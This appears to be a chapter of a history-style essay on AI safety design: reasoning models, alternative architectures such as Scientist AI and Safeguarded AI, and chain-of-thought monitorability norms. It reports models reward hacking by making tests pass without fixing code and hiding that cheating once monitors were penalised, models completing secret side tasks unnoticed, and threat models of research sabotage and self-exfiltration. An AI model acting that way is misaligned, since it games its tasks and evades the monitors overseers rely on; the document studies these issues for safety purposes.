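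Christiano recalls that people independently discovered the trick several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained GPT-3. In 2016 he had described a similar system, in which models trained with human feedback tackle harder problems by reasoning in steps. He had the idea early and for safety reasons, but other people would clearly have had it without him.

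The people who built o1 also describe a capabilities project. Hunter Lightman, who joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on its MathGen team, says in TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you* that the team was trying to improve the models' mathematical reasoning, which wasn't very good. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* calls combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind the Go program AlphaGo a "holy grail" for many leading labs. Metz (2024), in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*, reported that OpenAI was trying to stay ahead in a crowded market.

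OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 averaged 74% on a difficult maths exam for American high school students with one attempt at each question, compared with 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. The score kept improving as OpenAI used more computing power for training or gave the model longer to think. These results alone would have justified the design and made any developer want to copy it. One of Lanham's commenters had predicted in 2022 that bigger models trained end to end would eventually beat readable ones, but had also hoped that maths and programming, the subjects where o1 later improved most, might be exceptions because people can write down most of the reasoning they involve.

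There is some evidence that work on safety contributed. Four of the seven people who wrote OpenAI's 2023 report on step-by-step feedback, including Lightman and Ilya Sutskever, are listed as foundational contributors in OpenAI's credits for o1. The report presented its method as good for alignment, but they were also trying to make the models better at maths, and the overlap doesn't show which aim mattered more. When OpenAI released o1, it also reported safety benefits. The early version responded safely to 93% of the hardest prompts testing whether it could be talked into harmful answers, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. But OpenAI could have discovered these benefits after choosing the design for its performance.

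Safety seems to have had more influence on what OpenAI did with the chain of thought once it had one. The company decided not to train it to look acceptable, so that it would remain useful for monitoring, and showed users only a summary. OpenAI gave "competitive advantage" as one reason for hiding the full text. Hiding it also made the decision about training easier, because customers would never see it. Lanham had warned about this kind of training two years earlier, though nothing indicates that OpenAI got the idea from her.

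The Chinese company DeepSeek had the same commercial reasons to build a reasoning model but no comparable history of alignment research. It released its own in January 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company first trained a version called R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning without human examples to imitate. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages such as English and Chinese. So a developer that cares only about performance will still get a chain of thought, though possibly a less readable one.

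DeepSeek then added thousands of examples of reasoning in a more natural style and a reward for sticking to one language. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the company's finding that this reward caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance". DeepSeek said it accepted the loss because people preferred readable reasoning, which safety researchers also valued.

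## 2023 to 2026: building alternatives outside the leading labs

Speeding up a safer design still leaves the choice of architecture to the leading developers, so some researchers set out to build their own. The two best-funded attempts are at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that pays for speculative research. Neither had finished a system by December 2026, and both now spend more effort on adding safeguards to mainstream AI than on replacing it.

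### An AI that predicts but doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, became alarmed about AI after trying ChatGPT. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that he was the lead signatory of a 2023 open letter asking companies to pause work on their most powerful models for six months, and that the companies carried on. In spring 2024, Bengio started working on a different design. He and his colleagues described it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) and called it Scientist AI. He founded LawZero in June 2025 to build it.

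Like Karnofsky's tool AI, Scientist AI answers questions and leaves the acting to others. But Karnofsky thought a programmer only had to leave out the step that acts, whereas Bengio thinks that today's training can give a network goals even if nothing connects it to the outside world. A network that learns to imitate people may pick up their drives, such as wanting to stay alive. Rewarding it for answers that people like then teaches it to influence people. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose to avoid both problems in three stages:

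1. **Record who said what.** Software converts the training data into statements and separates claims from facts. If somebody wrote online that the earth is flat, the system records that this person made the claim on that date. Only direct measurements, completed calculations and proven theorems go in as facts. The network then has to explain why people write what they write, which is different from learning to write like them.
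2. **Predict.** The network estimates the probability that a statement is true, given all the data. For a hard question, a second component suggests intermediate statements, such as the outline of a proof. The network judges how likely these are and averages over them.
3. **Check for harm.** Separate code asks the network how likely a particular harm is if the system gives its answer, and how likely it is if the system stays silent. If answering raises the odds too much, the system withholds the answer.

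The third-stage check compares the odds of harm on a logarithmic scale. Suppose harm has a 0.1% chance if the system stays silent and a 1% chance if it answers. Answering raises the odds about tenfold, and the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so a system with a threshold of 2 would stay silent. It would also stay silent if answering raised the risk from one in a million to ten in a million, which makes the test very strict about rare harms.

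The most important rule is that training never takes account of what happens after the network answers. If a predictor in public use were rewarded whenever its forecasts came true, it could earn reward by announcing that a bank will fail, because depositors would rush to withdraw their money and cause the failure. A predictor that learns only from a fixed set of data earns no reward for starting a panic. Drexler wanted to train advisers on a similar principle.

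Bengio and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because a disaster would take many coordinated errors. Suppose, for example, that a disaster requires the network to underestimate the danger on 20 separate questions, with a 10% chance of doing so on each. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 20 is 10^-20. Real errors often aren't independent, since one mistake about chemistry could spoil all 20 answers. The proof therefore has to assume that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training might produce, and that training doesn't favour them. These assumptions seem plausible when nothing rewards the network for causing harm, but they need testing on real networks, and LawZero has proposed experiments to do so.

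LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor. The exclusion of agents matters most commercially, because developers now sell them, and LawZero is itself researching agentic versions. The first stage is also only a list of requirements, with no algorithm for meeting them. Any such algorithm will have to sort an enormous amount of text, and each opinion it misclassifies as fact will bring back some of the problem the design was supposed to remove.

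LawZero raised about US$30 million from donors at its launch and later won a grant from the Gates Foundation, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*. In September 2026, it announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada. This is a large sum for a safety non-profit, but Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost about as much every two days that summer.

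LawZero had roughly 40 staff in July 2026. Its published research is mostly theory and experiments on other groups' language models. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic article about the project. The first is likely to be a guardrail that monitors agents such as Claude and blocks actions it rates as too dangerous. Catherine Saine, a vice-president at LawZero, told Patriquin that she hopes to work with companies such as the Canadian developer Cohere, and that "maybe at the end" there will be a new model to compete with ChatGPT. No leading developer has announced that it will use any of LawZero's work.

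### Proofs about a model of the world

Bengio also helped to define a second approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which he wrote with David Dalrymple and others. The paper describes systems with three parts. A world model describes mathematically whatever the AI might affect. A safety specification states what must not happen, and a verifier checks that the AI satisfies the specification in the world model. The result is a number, such as a less than one-in-a-million chance that a power grid fails in a given year.

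The world model only has to describe the parts of the world that matter to the specification, and it should overestimate danger where possible. But the guarantee is only as reliable as the model. If the engineers forget that a storm can bring down two power lines at once, the power may still go out even though the proof is correct.

The verifier can be far simpler than the AI it checks. Suppose a controller halves the error in a line's voltage every second. The square of the error then falls to a quarter of its value each second, which proves that the voltage settles wherever it starts. Mathematicians call a quantity that always falls until the system is stable a Lyapunov function. If the controller is a neural network, a suitable function may be too complicated for a person to write, but another network can search for one. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that checking such a function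 takes much less work than finding it, so a small, trusted program can check what an untrusted AI finds.

Dalrymple started ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to develop these methods, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives its budget as £59 million. He hoped to show that AI with guarantees could do valuable work, and so build a consensus that people should use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proofs. An early admirer called the plan "the most credible alternative to scaled transformers" in *Davidad’s Provably Safe AI Architecture*. This overstates how far the plan departed from transformers. The gatekeeper would check a system's outputs, and that system could still be a transformer, so the plan would mainly have changed how people used the dominant design.

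The programme gave up much of this ambition within two years. ARIA had planned to fund a team to train specialised AI that could use its mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he would probably have rejected every applicant, because he expected ordinary frontier models to gain most of the necessary abilities. ARIA cancelled the funding competition and moved the £18 million to the tools. By May 2026 Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, thought it had become less likely that countries would agree on gatekeepers in time. ARIA had also hoped that companies might not openly release AI with dangerous uses, but now says that rapid progress has proved that hypothesis wrong.

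Most of the remaining effort goes into mathematical tools and computer security. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to prove that real software and hardware are secure, including code that runs on millions of Android phones and systems for containing AI agents. This work may be very useful, but it doesn't require developers to change their models.

Developers may still adopt the tools, much as they adopted RLHF. ARIA will release the tools openly, and Dalrymple expects frontier companies to train models with them, since a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of test cases.

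Dalrymple has also become less worried about the mainstream. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no more progress. One person's estimate is weak evidence about the real risk, but the change shows that an alternative can lose its most committed advocate without anyone proving it technically wrong.

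### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022, wanted AI whose limits people could predict without a proof. In February 2023, its founders Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour proposed "cognitive emulation", which meant building systems that solve problems through the same kinds of steps a person uses. Unlike whole brain emulation, it would copy human reasoning without reproducing the brain's biology.

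The argument is that people already understand people. An employer knows roughly what an accountant can do and what mistakes to expect, and can be confident that the accountant won't suddenly work out how to break into every bank in the country. Nobody understands a new language model this well. Conjecture planned to divide tasks into parts that an engineer could understand and to rely as little as possible on large networks, whose unexplained abilities Leahy and Alfour called "magic".

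Ought's process-based systems had a similar structure, but cognitive emulation also deliberately limits what the system can do. Leahy and Alfour accepted that a system confined to human-like reasoning would be less capable than one without limits. The alignment tax therefore grows over time. A company that forwent superhuman ability gave up little in early 2023, when nobody was selling it, but gives up much more in 2026. The design also depends on knowing that the system actually follows the human-like steps it displays, which is the problem Lanham found with chains of thought.

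Private investors, including Nat Friedman and Patrick and John Collison, funded Conjecture, which also sold products such as a transcription tool. In December 2024 Conjecture published a roadmap that called its approach "cognitive software". By late 2026 it had not shown a cognitive emulation that could compete with a general-purpose model, and no leading developer had said it was building one.

### Working out the motives first

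Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety and works at the non-profit Astera Institute, thinks language models may never become AGI, and expects somebody will eventually build it with methods closer to the brain's. In a series of posts in 2022, he asked what safety researchers should find out before that happens. He isn't trying to build a competing system himself.

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The larger part, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume, starts life knowing almost nothing and learns how the world works. The smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn circuits that make some things feel good and others bad. These circuits make people want food and company, and make most people care about a friend who is hurt. A brain-like AGI would need both parts, and its programmers would have to write the second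 one themselves.

The danger depends on whether researchers first understand the learning part or the motives. If they work out the learning part first, anyone can attach it to a crude motive, such as increasing a bank balance. The resulting AGI could understand people extremely well without caring about them at all. If they work out the motives first, they still can't build an AGI, but they will know how to give one something like compassion once the learning part is understood. Research on motives should therefore advance safety while hardly hastening AGI, as differential technological development requires. Byrnes thinks that by default the learning part will be understood first, because neuroscientists interested in AI mostly study the cortex.

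The research is difficult because the two parts are not completely separate. An inborn circuit that responds to a friend's sadness has to detect it, but the brain learns that concept during life and stores it in a pattern that evolution could not have set in advance. Byrnes suspects that crude inborn detectors for things like faces and voices help the circuit find the right learned patterns. To test an idea like this, he has to think about how the cortex learns.

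That is why Byrnes limits what he publishes. He writes at length about motives but much less about learning algorithms, because a good explanation of the cortex could give a developer the missing half. The drawback is that other researchers can't check the reasoning he withholds. MIRI accepted the same drawback in 2018, but Byrnes has a clearer rule about which results are dangerous, and he publishes most of his work.

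No developer can adopt the plan until somebody knows how to build the learning part. Adopting it might then take little extra work, because the developer would have to choose some motives for the AGI anyway. But a company might prefer an AGI that is obedient, or simply profitable, to one that is kind. Language models have also become far more capable since 2022 than most people expected, which counts against Byrnes's forecast, though it doesn't rule out a later change of method.

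### Why a dominant design is hard to displace

If Byrnes is right, a new design will displace language models because it works better. A design whose main advantage is safety would be harder to get adopted, because developers have already invested heavily in language models.

This is partly because a company that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing needs products to sell soon and can't wait for an unfamiliar design to catch up. Thousands of engineers also know how to train a transformer and what to do when the training goes wrong, while almost nobody has that experience with a Scientist AI. Some of that knowledge is in software and some is in people's heads, so a rival can't acquire all of it by reading papers.

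Hardware also affects which approaches succeed. In a 2020 essay, Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the important ideas by the end of the 1980s but lacked chips that could run them fast enough. Graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games, later turned out to be very good at the necessary arithmetic. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

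The transformer benefited from the same lottery. It can process every position in a training text at once, whereas earlier language networks read one word at a time and left most of a graphics chip idle. Chip makers have since added features specifically for transformers, which puts competing architectures at a further disadvantage. Hooker estimated that developing a new chip takes two or three years and costs $30 million to $80 million, and no company will spend that on a design without customers.

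The alternatives differ a lot in how much they can benefit from existing chips and engineers' experience. Scientist AI is a neural network and can use existing chips, and ARIA's tools work with ordinary language models. Conjecture wanted software that people can understand to do much of what large networks do, so it could benefit less from either the chips or the experience.

### The precedent of nuclear reactors

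In 1990, the economist Robin Cowan studied an earlier case, nuclear power. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which cool the fuel with ordinary water. Many engineers considered other designs better, including gas-cooled reactors and the Canadian type, which uses heavy water. Cowan argued that light water became dominant mainly because the US Navy chose it for submarines in the early 1950s.

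The Navy wanted a compact reactor quickly, and it paid for years of work on the light water design. When electricity companies became interested, light water was already far ahead of other designs. American manufacturers then sold power stations at a loss, for fixed prices, to get more orders and experience. The American government also promoted the design in Europe, and France gave up its own gas-cooled reactors in 1969.

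A worse design can win this way. Suppose the first reactor of type A costs 100 and the first of type B costs 90, and each cost falls by 20% whenever the number built doubles. B is always 10% cheaper than A when the same number of each has been built. But if the Navy has already paid for 16 reactors of type A, the latest costs 100 × 0.8^4 = 41, and a buyer comparing 41 with 90 will choose A. Somebody would have to pay extra for 11 reactors of type B before the twelfth matched that price, and A would keep getting cheaper in the meantime.

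Video games paid for the early development of the chips later used for neural networks, roughly as submarines paid for the early development of light-water reactors. Cowan's history also offers some encouragement for LawZero. Canada kept its heavy-water design and Britain went on building gas-cooled reactors for decades because their governments supported them. Public money can sustain an alternative, though neither country persuaded most of the world to adopt its design.

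AI developers are probably less locked in than electricity companies were. A reactor takes years to build and runs for decades, while AI developers train new models every few months and can test a new design on a small scale first. AI can also do some of the engineering, which should make an alternative cheaper to develop now than in 2020.

Gas-cooled reactors were already supplying electricity when light-water reactors took over, so Cowan could reasonably ask whether the better design had lost. By contrast, nobody has yet built a Scientist AI or a cognitive emulation that matches a frontier model. Developers might be ignoring these designs because of lock-in or because the designs don't work well enough, and only a working system can show which explanation is right.

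### Does an alternative have to win?

LawZero says it doesn't need to replace anybody's model. Sam Ramadori, its executive director, told Patriquin that his staff would open champagne if other models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product. A guardrail avoids most of the lock-in because a developer can keep its model, chips and engineers. A bank could run the guardrail on agents it buys even if their developer didn't agree, and the bank's insurer might require one, since major insurers have already balked at covering losses caused by AI.

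But a guardrail can only block a harmful plan if it recognises the harm, and an agent that knows much more than the guardrail about computer security could take steps that look innocent to it. A simple program can check a proof written by a far more capable one, but it can't predict the effects of an action in the open world. Scientist AI would therefore probably have to stay close to the frontier, and funding equal to two days of Anthropic's spending won't keep it there for long unless the design is much more efficient.

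LawZero's predictor also has to beat the monitors that developers already make from their own models. A predictor trained differently from the agent is less likely to share its blind spots or help it hide something, which is a good reason to want an outside one. But LawZero hasn't yet shown that its predictor would catch more.

A working alternative could be valuable even if nobody used it, because it would weaken the excuse that there is no other way to build powerful AI. Governments also find it easier to require something that exists. But the demonstration would have to be fairly large to convince developers, who have seen many methods work on small models and then fall behind at larger scales. They could reasonably say that a small Scientist AI proves little about a superhuman one.

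Succeeding as a safeguard could also make the original aim harder to achieve. American regulators mostly responded to worries about accidents at light-water reactors by demanding stronger containment buildings and better emergency cooling, and electricity companies kept buying the same kind of reactor. A good guardrail could similarly make agents safe enough to sell, which would give developers less reason to change the agents' underlying design.

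## 2025 to mid-2026: a professional consensus on readable reasoning

While LawZero and ARIA were looking for something safer than today's models, a larger group of researchers, many of them at the leading developers, tried to protect a safety feature those models already had, their readable reasoning. They wanted developers to keep it even if an alternative started to work better.

### The July 2025 paper

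*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) set out the case for readable reasoning. Its 41 authors included 11 from Google DeepMind, six from OpenAI, five from Anthropic, one each from Meta and Amazon, and six from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Some had a say in what their companies built. Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen led research at OpenAI, and Shane Legg had co-founded DeepMind. None of Anthropic's founders signed, nor did anyone from xAI or a Chinese developer. The authors noted that they were speaking for themselves and not necessarily for their employers.

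A model may write out its reasoning because it has to, as a transformer does on hard enough tasks, or because it tends to. The tendency lets an overseer catch some misbehaviour on easier tasks too, but training could remove that tendency. Korbak and colleagues therefore put more weight on the cases where a model has to write out its reasoning. They think the worst things an AI might do, such as secretly sabotaging research or copying itself out of a company's computers, probably take so much planning that a transformer would have to write some of it down. They admit this is an open question. Some dangerous actions may need little thought, especially once people routinely trust AI with important tasks, and a model might write down only the innocent part of its reasoning.

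Reinforcement learning that rewards only results might let a model's written reasoning drift away from ordinary English, and training a model to have acceptable-looking thoughts might make that reasoning misleading. A new architecture could make the written reasoning even less useful, because a model that can reason at length internally no longer has to write its reasoning down. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak, who had by then joined OpenAI, called this threat "probably most worrying".

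The paper's requests are mild by comparison. It recommends that developers work out how to measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) and consider them when training and releasing models. It says developers "might consider whether to proceed" with a design whose reasoning nobody can monitor, and should record the decision in the system card if they deploy the model. A developer could therefore follow the recommendations and still switch to latent reasoning, as long as it weighed the risks and documented its decision.

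Korbak and colleagues say they avoided firm commitments about training because some ways of supervising a model's reasoning might make the model much safer, and a strict promise to leave the reasoning alone would rule them out. That reason is sensible but has little to do with latent reasoning. A more likely explanation for the soft wording on architecture is that over half the authors worked for companies that a stronger demand would have bound, so fewer of them would have signed it.

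They were also unsure how long readable reasoning would help. In a forum post about the paper, also titled *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, they recalled that many safety researchers in 2018 had expected AI to consist of opaque agents trained by reinforcement learning, and said the field had been lucky. They thought their approach might not work for superintelligence, but hoped a few more years of readable reasoning would let researchers study capable models and practise other safety methods.

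Six months later, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, went slightly further. Its *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers, "all else equal", prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long calculations, until researchers can learn as much from looking inside the network as from reading its reasoning. It gives the example of a developer rejecting a change that would make a model slightly more capable but much harder to read.

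The qualifier "all else equal" weakens the advice, since a developer would only consider latent reasoning if it worked better or cost less. The Frontier Model Forum also says that other considerations may override its advice. Still, it was telling its members, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to count the loss of readable reasoning as a significant drawback of an architecture. Safety researchers had rarely got the industry to say anything so specific about design. But the industry gave up little by saying it in January 2026, because no latent reasoning model could yet compete with the best transformers.

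### Leaving the written thoughts alone

A related norm is that developers should not train a model to make its thoughts look acceptable. OpenAI had avoided such training since it released o1 in 2024, and in March 2025 it published an experiment that showed why.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a model that was being trained to complete partly finished programs so that they passed a set of tests. Sometimes it cheated by getting the tests to pass without fixing the program, and the cheating was often explicit in its chain of thought. A second model, GPT-4o, monitored it and caught far more of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought as well as see the actions. Two of the cheats had spread to nearly all the training tasks before staff fixed the faults that allowed them.

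The researchers then lowered the model's reward whenever the monitor flagged its thoughts. The model cheated less and solved more tasks honestly, but the monitor now missed almost all of the cheating that remained. OpenAI concluded that a small gain in performance wasn't worth losing the monitor, and strongly recommended that other developers avoid putting heavy pressure on their models' chains of thought.

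This norm is more likely than the advice on architecture to have changed developers' behaviour, because following it can mean giving up some capability. OpenAI's own experiment showed that training on the thoughts could produce a more capable model, at least in the short run. But readable thoughts are also commercially useful. They helped OpenAI's engineers find faults in the training tasks that would otherwise have taught the model bad habits.

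It isn't always clear what the norm forbids. DeepSeek's reward for sticking to one language trains the chain of thought, but it makes the text easier to read. Both the July paper and the industry brief allow supervision of individual reasoning steps if that turns out to be safer overall. Neither recommends showing the full text to the public, because customers' complaints about ugly or embarrassing thoughts would give companies a reason to clean them up.

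### How well the companies complied

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally broken the norm. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that a technical error gave the software that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error was confined to office work, tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and maths problems. It had also affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic didn't know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

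Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier incidents. A separate error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's chains of thought had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, thinks the large error was easy to find. If 8% of samples had the fault, someone checking 100 random samples of what the reward software received would have had a 0.92^100 chance of missing it, or about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, so the same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it. Redwood guesses that a reliable process for catching faulty training tasks would have taken a couple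 of person-weeks to set up. It also points out that Anthropic's safety case did not depend much on readable reasoning, so keeping reasoning readable was not a top priority there.

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' chains of thought out of training. OpenAI then built a system to scan its past training runs and found that it had made the same kind of mistake. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the models that graded its work had access to the chain of thought in 1.5% of the relevant attempts. OpenAI argued that this had probably done little harm, because the graders gave similar scores with and without the chain of thought and the model's monitorability stayed fairly constant during the faulty training.

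OpenAI let Redwood Research see a draft of its findings and changed it in response to criticism. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had. He put the chance that the training had taught the models to stop mentioning worrying goals at perhaps 3%. But even a very weak effect on the grades could add up over a huge training run, and OpenAI treats the size of its runs as a trade secret. He also warned activists and employees against focusing too much on the norm against grading CoT, because training a model to give acceptable answers can also affect its thoughts, and may matter more than a few accidents.

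Outsiders would probably never have discovered these breaches if the companies hadn't reported them, so the reports are fairly good evidence that people inside both companies took the norm seriously. It is less encouraging that Anthropic broke a widely accepted norm when a few weeks' work would have prevented the breach and no competitor was forcing it to. Keeping to the norm when choosing an architecture could require a far greater sacrifice.

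### Measuring what a monitor can see

OpenAI did the most visible work in response to the paper's request for better measurements. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 environments and defined monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict something about a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated, from the information available to the monitor.

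The evaluations work in three ways:

- **Changing something.** Researchers add a hint to a question, for example, and test whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought that the hint changed the answer.
- **Checking the method.** Some maths problems have only a few possible solutions. Experts list them, and the monitor has to work out which one the model used.
- **Checking the result.** Researchers measure some property of the finished work, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task, and test whether the monitor can predict it.

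In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and answers. Models that thought for longer were easier to monitor. Across two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early on and then changed little, although many researchers had expected heavy reinforcement learning to damage it. There were exceptions, such as one test of whether models were telling users what they wanted to hear, where the monitor did very badly.

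The result most relevant to design came from OpenAI, which trained a family of models with widely varying amounts of computing power. A larger model can do more work inside each pass, so it can reach the same answer with less written reasoning. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can often nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. It called the extra computing and slight loss of ability a "monitorability tax", and said developers might have to accept it in high-stakes uses. Tamera Lanham had hoped for a similar trade in 2022, when she suggested giving models fewer layers. OpenAI trained each size only once, and one model didn't fit the pattern, so the exact size of the tax is uncertain.

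A monitor is also less useful if the model can control what its thoughts reveal. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about how to write the thoughts, such as entirely in lower case. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noticed that they were failing but still did not comply. Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. In one small model, control fell more than tenfold during training.

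OpenAI admits that following a style instruction is only a stand-in for what people worry about, which is a model that controls its thoughts for its own purposes. Anthropic's April report is slightly less reassuring. When models had to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of the cases with long chains of thought. That rate is low, but earlier models had hardly ever succeeded.

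OpenAI promised to report both kinds of measurement in its system cards, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. That met one of the July paper's requests, although *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* audited the three leading developers and found that none published everything outsiders would need. More fundamentally, the measurements covered models that had to write in order to think for long, so a good score didn't show what would happen if a developer removed that need.

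### Would developers move to latent reasoning?

The best-known forecast, *AI 2027*, appeared three months before the July paper. It is a detailed scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, and was co-written by Daniel Kokotajlo, who also signed that paper. In March 2027, OpenBrain enables its AI to feed internal numbers back into the model's early layers, so the AI no longer has to turn each thought into a word. Researchers can then follow its reasoning only by asking it for a summary or trying to interpret the numbers.

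The technical case for doing this is strong. The list of numbers inside the model could carry over 1,000 times as much information as a single token. The scenario's authors had to explain why leading companies weren't already using latent reasoning. Their answer was the cost of training. If the model's thoughts at each word depend on its finished thoughts at the previous one, it has to go through its training text in order, and so loses the transformer's advantage of processing every position at once. (Recurrent depth largely avoids this by repeating layers at each position separately.)

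Latent reasoning raises costs mainly in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model already writes its answers one token at a time, so latent reasoning adds much less cost there. If, hypothetically, latent reasoning tripled the cost of pretraining and left the cost of reinforcement learning unchanged, the increase in total training cost would depend on how much of the original cost came from pretraining.

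| Pretraining : reinforcement learning | Total cost before | Total cost after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 : 1 | 101 | 301 | 198% |
| 1 : 1 | 2 | 4 | 100% |
| 1 : 10 | 11 | 13 | 18% |

According to *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a review from the research group Aether, companies until recently spent about 100 times as much on pretraining as on post-training, but xAI seemed to have spent similar amounts on each for Grok 4. If that trend continued, the main obstacle to latent reasoning would shrink even if no one solved it. Partly for this reason, *AI 2027* forecasts that latent reasoning will look much more worthwhile by April 2027.

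Early experiments were less impressive. Meta's Coconut system, which feeds a model's internal numbers back in as its next input, needed about a third as many passes through the network to solve school maths problems as written reasoning did. But it got 34.1% of them right, compared with 42.9% for the same small model when it wrote its reasoning out (Arike, 2025, *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning*). Huginn, a model with recurrent depth, did much better than a similar model without loops, though the best conventional model in the comparison still beat it at maths and programming. Huginn's makers had a small budget, so it was hard to say how the design would do at the scale of a leading model.

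Developers have other reasons to keep models reasoning in words. Pretraining data is nearly all text, including millions of examples of people reasoning step by step, and no comparable data exists for reasoning in a model's internal numbers. Readable thoughts also help companies debug their models and detect misuse. Researchers had been trying to train similar looping networks for about 30 years without getting them to work well at scale.

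Forecasters were divided on whether AIs would keep reasoning in text. By August 2025, 13 people had answered Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025). Their median date was 19 June 2027, and they gave a one in four chance of a release before 18 September 2026. With so few forecasters, the exact dates mean little. *13 Arguments* quotes a prediction market that gave a 47% chance that the first transformative AIs would think mainly in text. A developer reading these forecasts in 2025 had no grounds for assuming that its rivals would stick with text for long.

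One commenter on Arike's post questioned whether latent reasoning would replace written reasoning at all. GPT-4 could do some things in a single pass that GPT-3.5 had to write out, yet people used no less written reasoning with GPT-4 and applied it to harder problems. A model with latent reasoning might likewise write as much as before and achieve more. Arike replied that when two models are about equally capable, the one that can do less in each pass is still safer, because it is less able to form a deceptive plan without writing it out. Both could be right, since a model's text could remain informative to an overseer even if the model could also do more without writing.

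Few people expected safety alone to decide the matter. *13 Arguments* called it unlikely that companies would keep readable reasoning for long if latent reasoning proved much more capable, although the July paper offered some hope. A commenter expected every company to switch to latent reasoning once it had dealt with the immediate side effects, since even Anthropic was building frontier models.

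*AI 2027* was partly an attempt to influence developers' choice of architecture. In the ending where humanity survives, companies notice the danger, accept weaker models and keep them reasoning in English. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, another of the scenario's authors hopes that researchers who consider latent reasoning will think, "isn't this the decision that doomed humanity in that AI 2027 thing?" The essay argues that if AI develops as fast as in the scenario, its safety will depend mostly on a few people inside the companies, so it is worth giving them a story they will remember.

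### A game between two companies

Delaney, Guest and Araujo call this a coordination problem in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept their models readable, but each one may give up readability for fear of falling behind. A simple game with two companies shows how this happens. The numbers show how well the first company does, and the second faces the same choice.

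| | Rival stays readable | Rival goes opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **Company stays readable** | 3 | 1 |
| **Company goes opaque** | 4 | 2 |

If the rival stays readable, the company gets 4 by switching and 3 by staying. If the rival switches, the company gets 2 by switching and 1 by staying. Whatever the rival does, the company gains 1 by switching and the rival loses 2. The rival reasons the same way, so both switch and get 2 each, though they could have had 3 each by staying readable.

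Suppose that readable reasoning is worth an extra amount *v* to any company that keeps it, because it helps to find faults or reassures customers. Staying readable then yields 3 + *v* against 4, or 1 + *v* against 2, so the company does it only if *v* is more than 1. Benefits to the rest of the world don't affect this choice, however large they are, unless something makes them count toward the company's own payoff.

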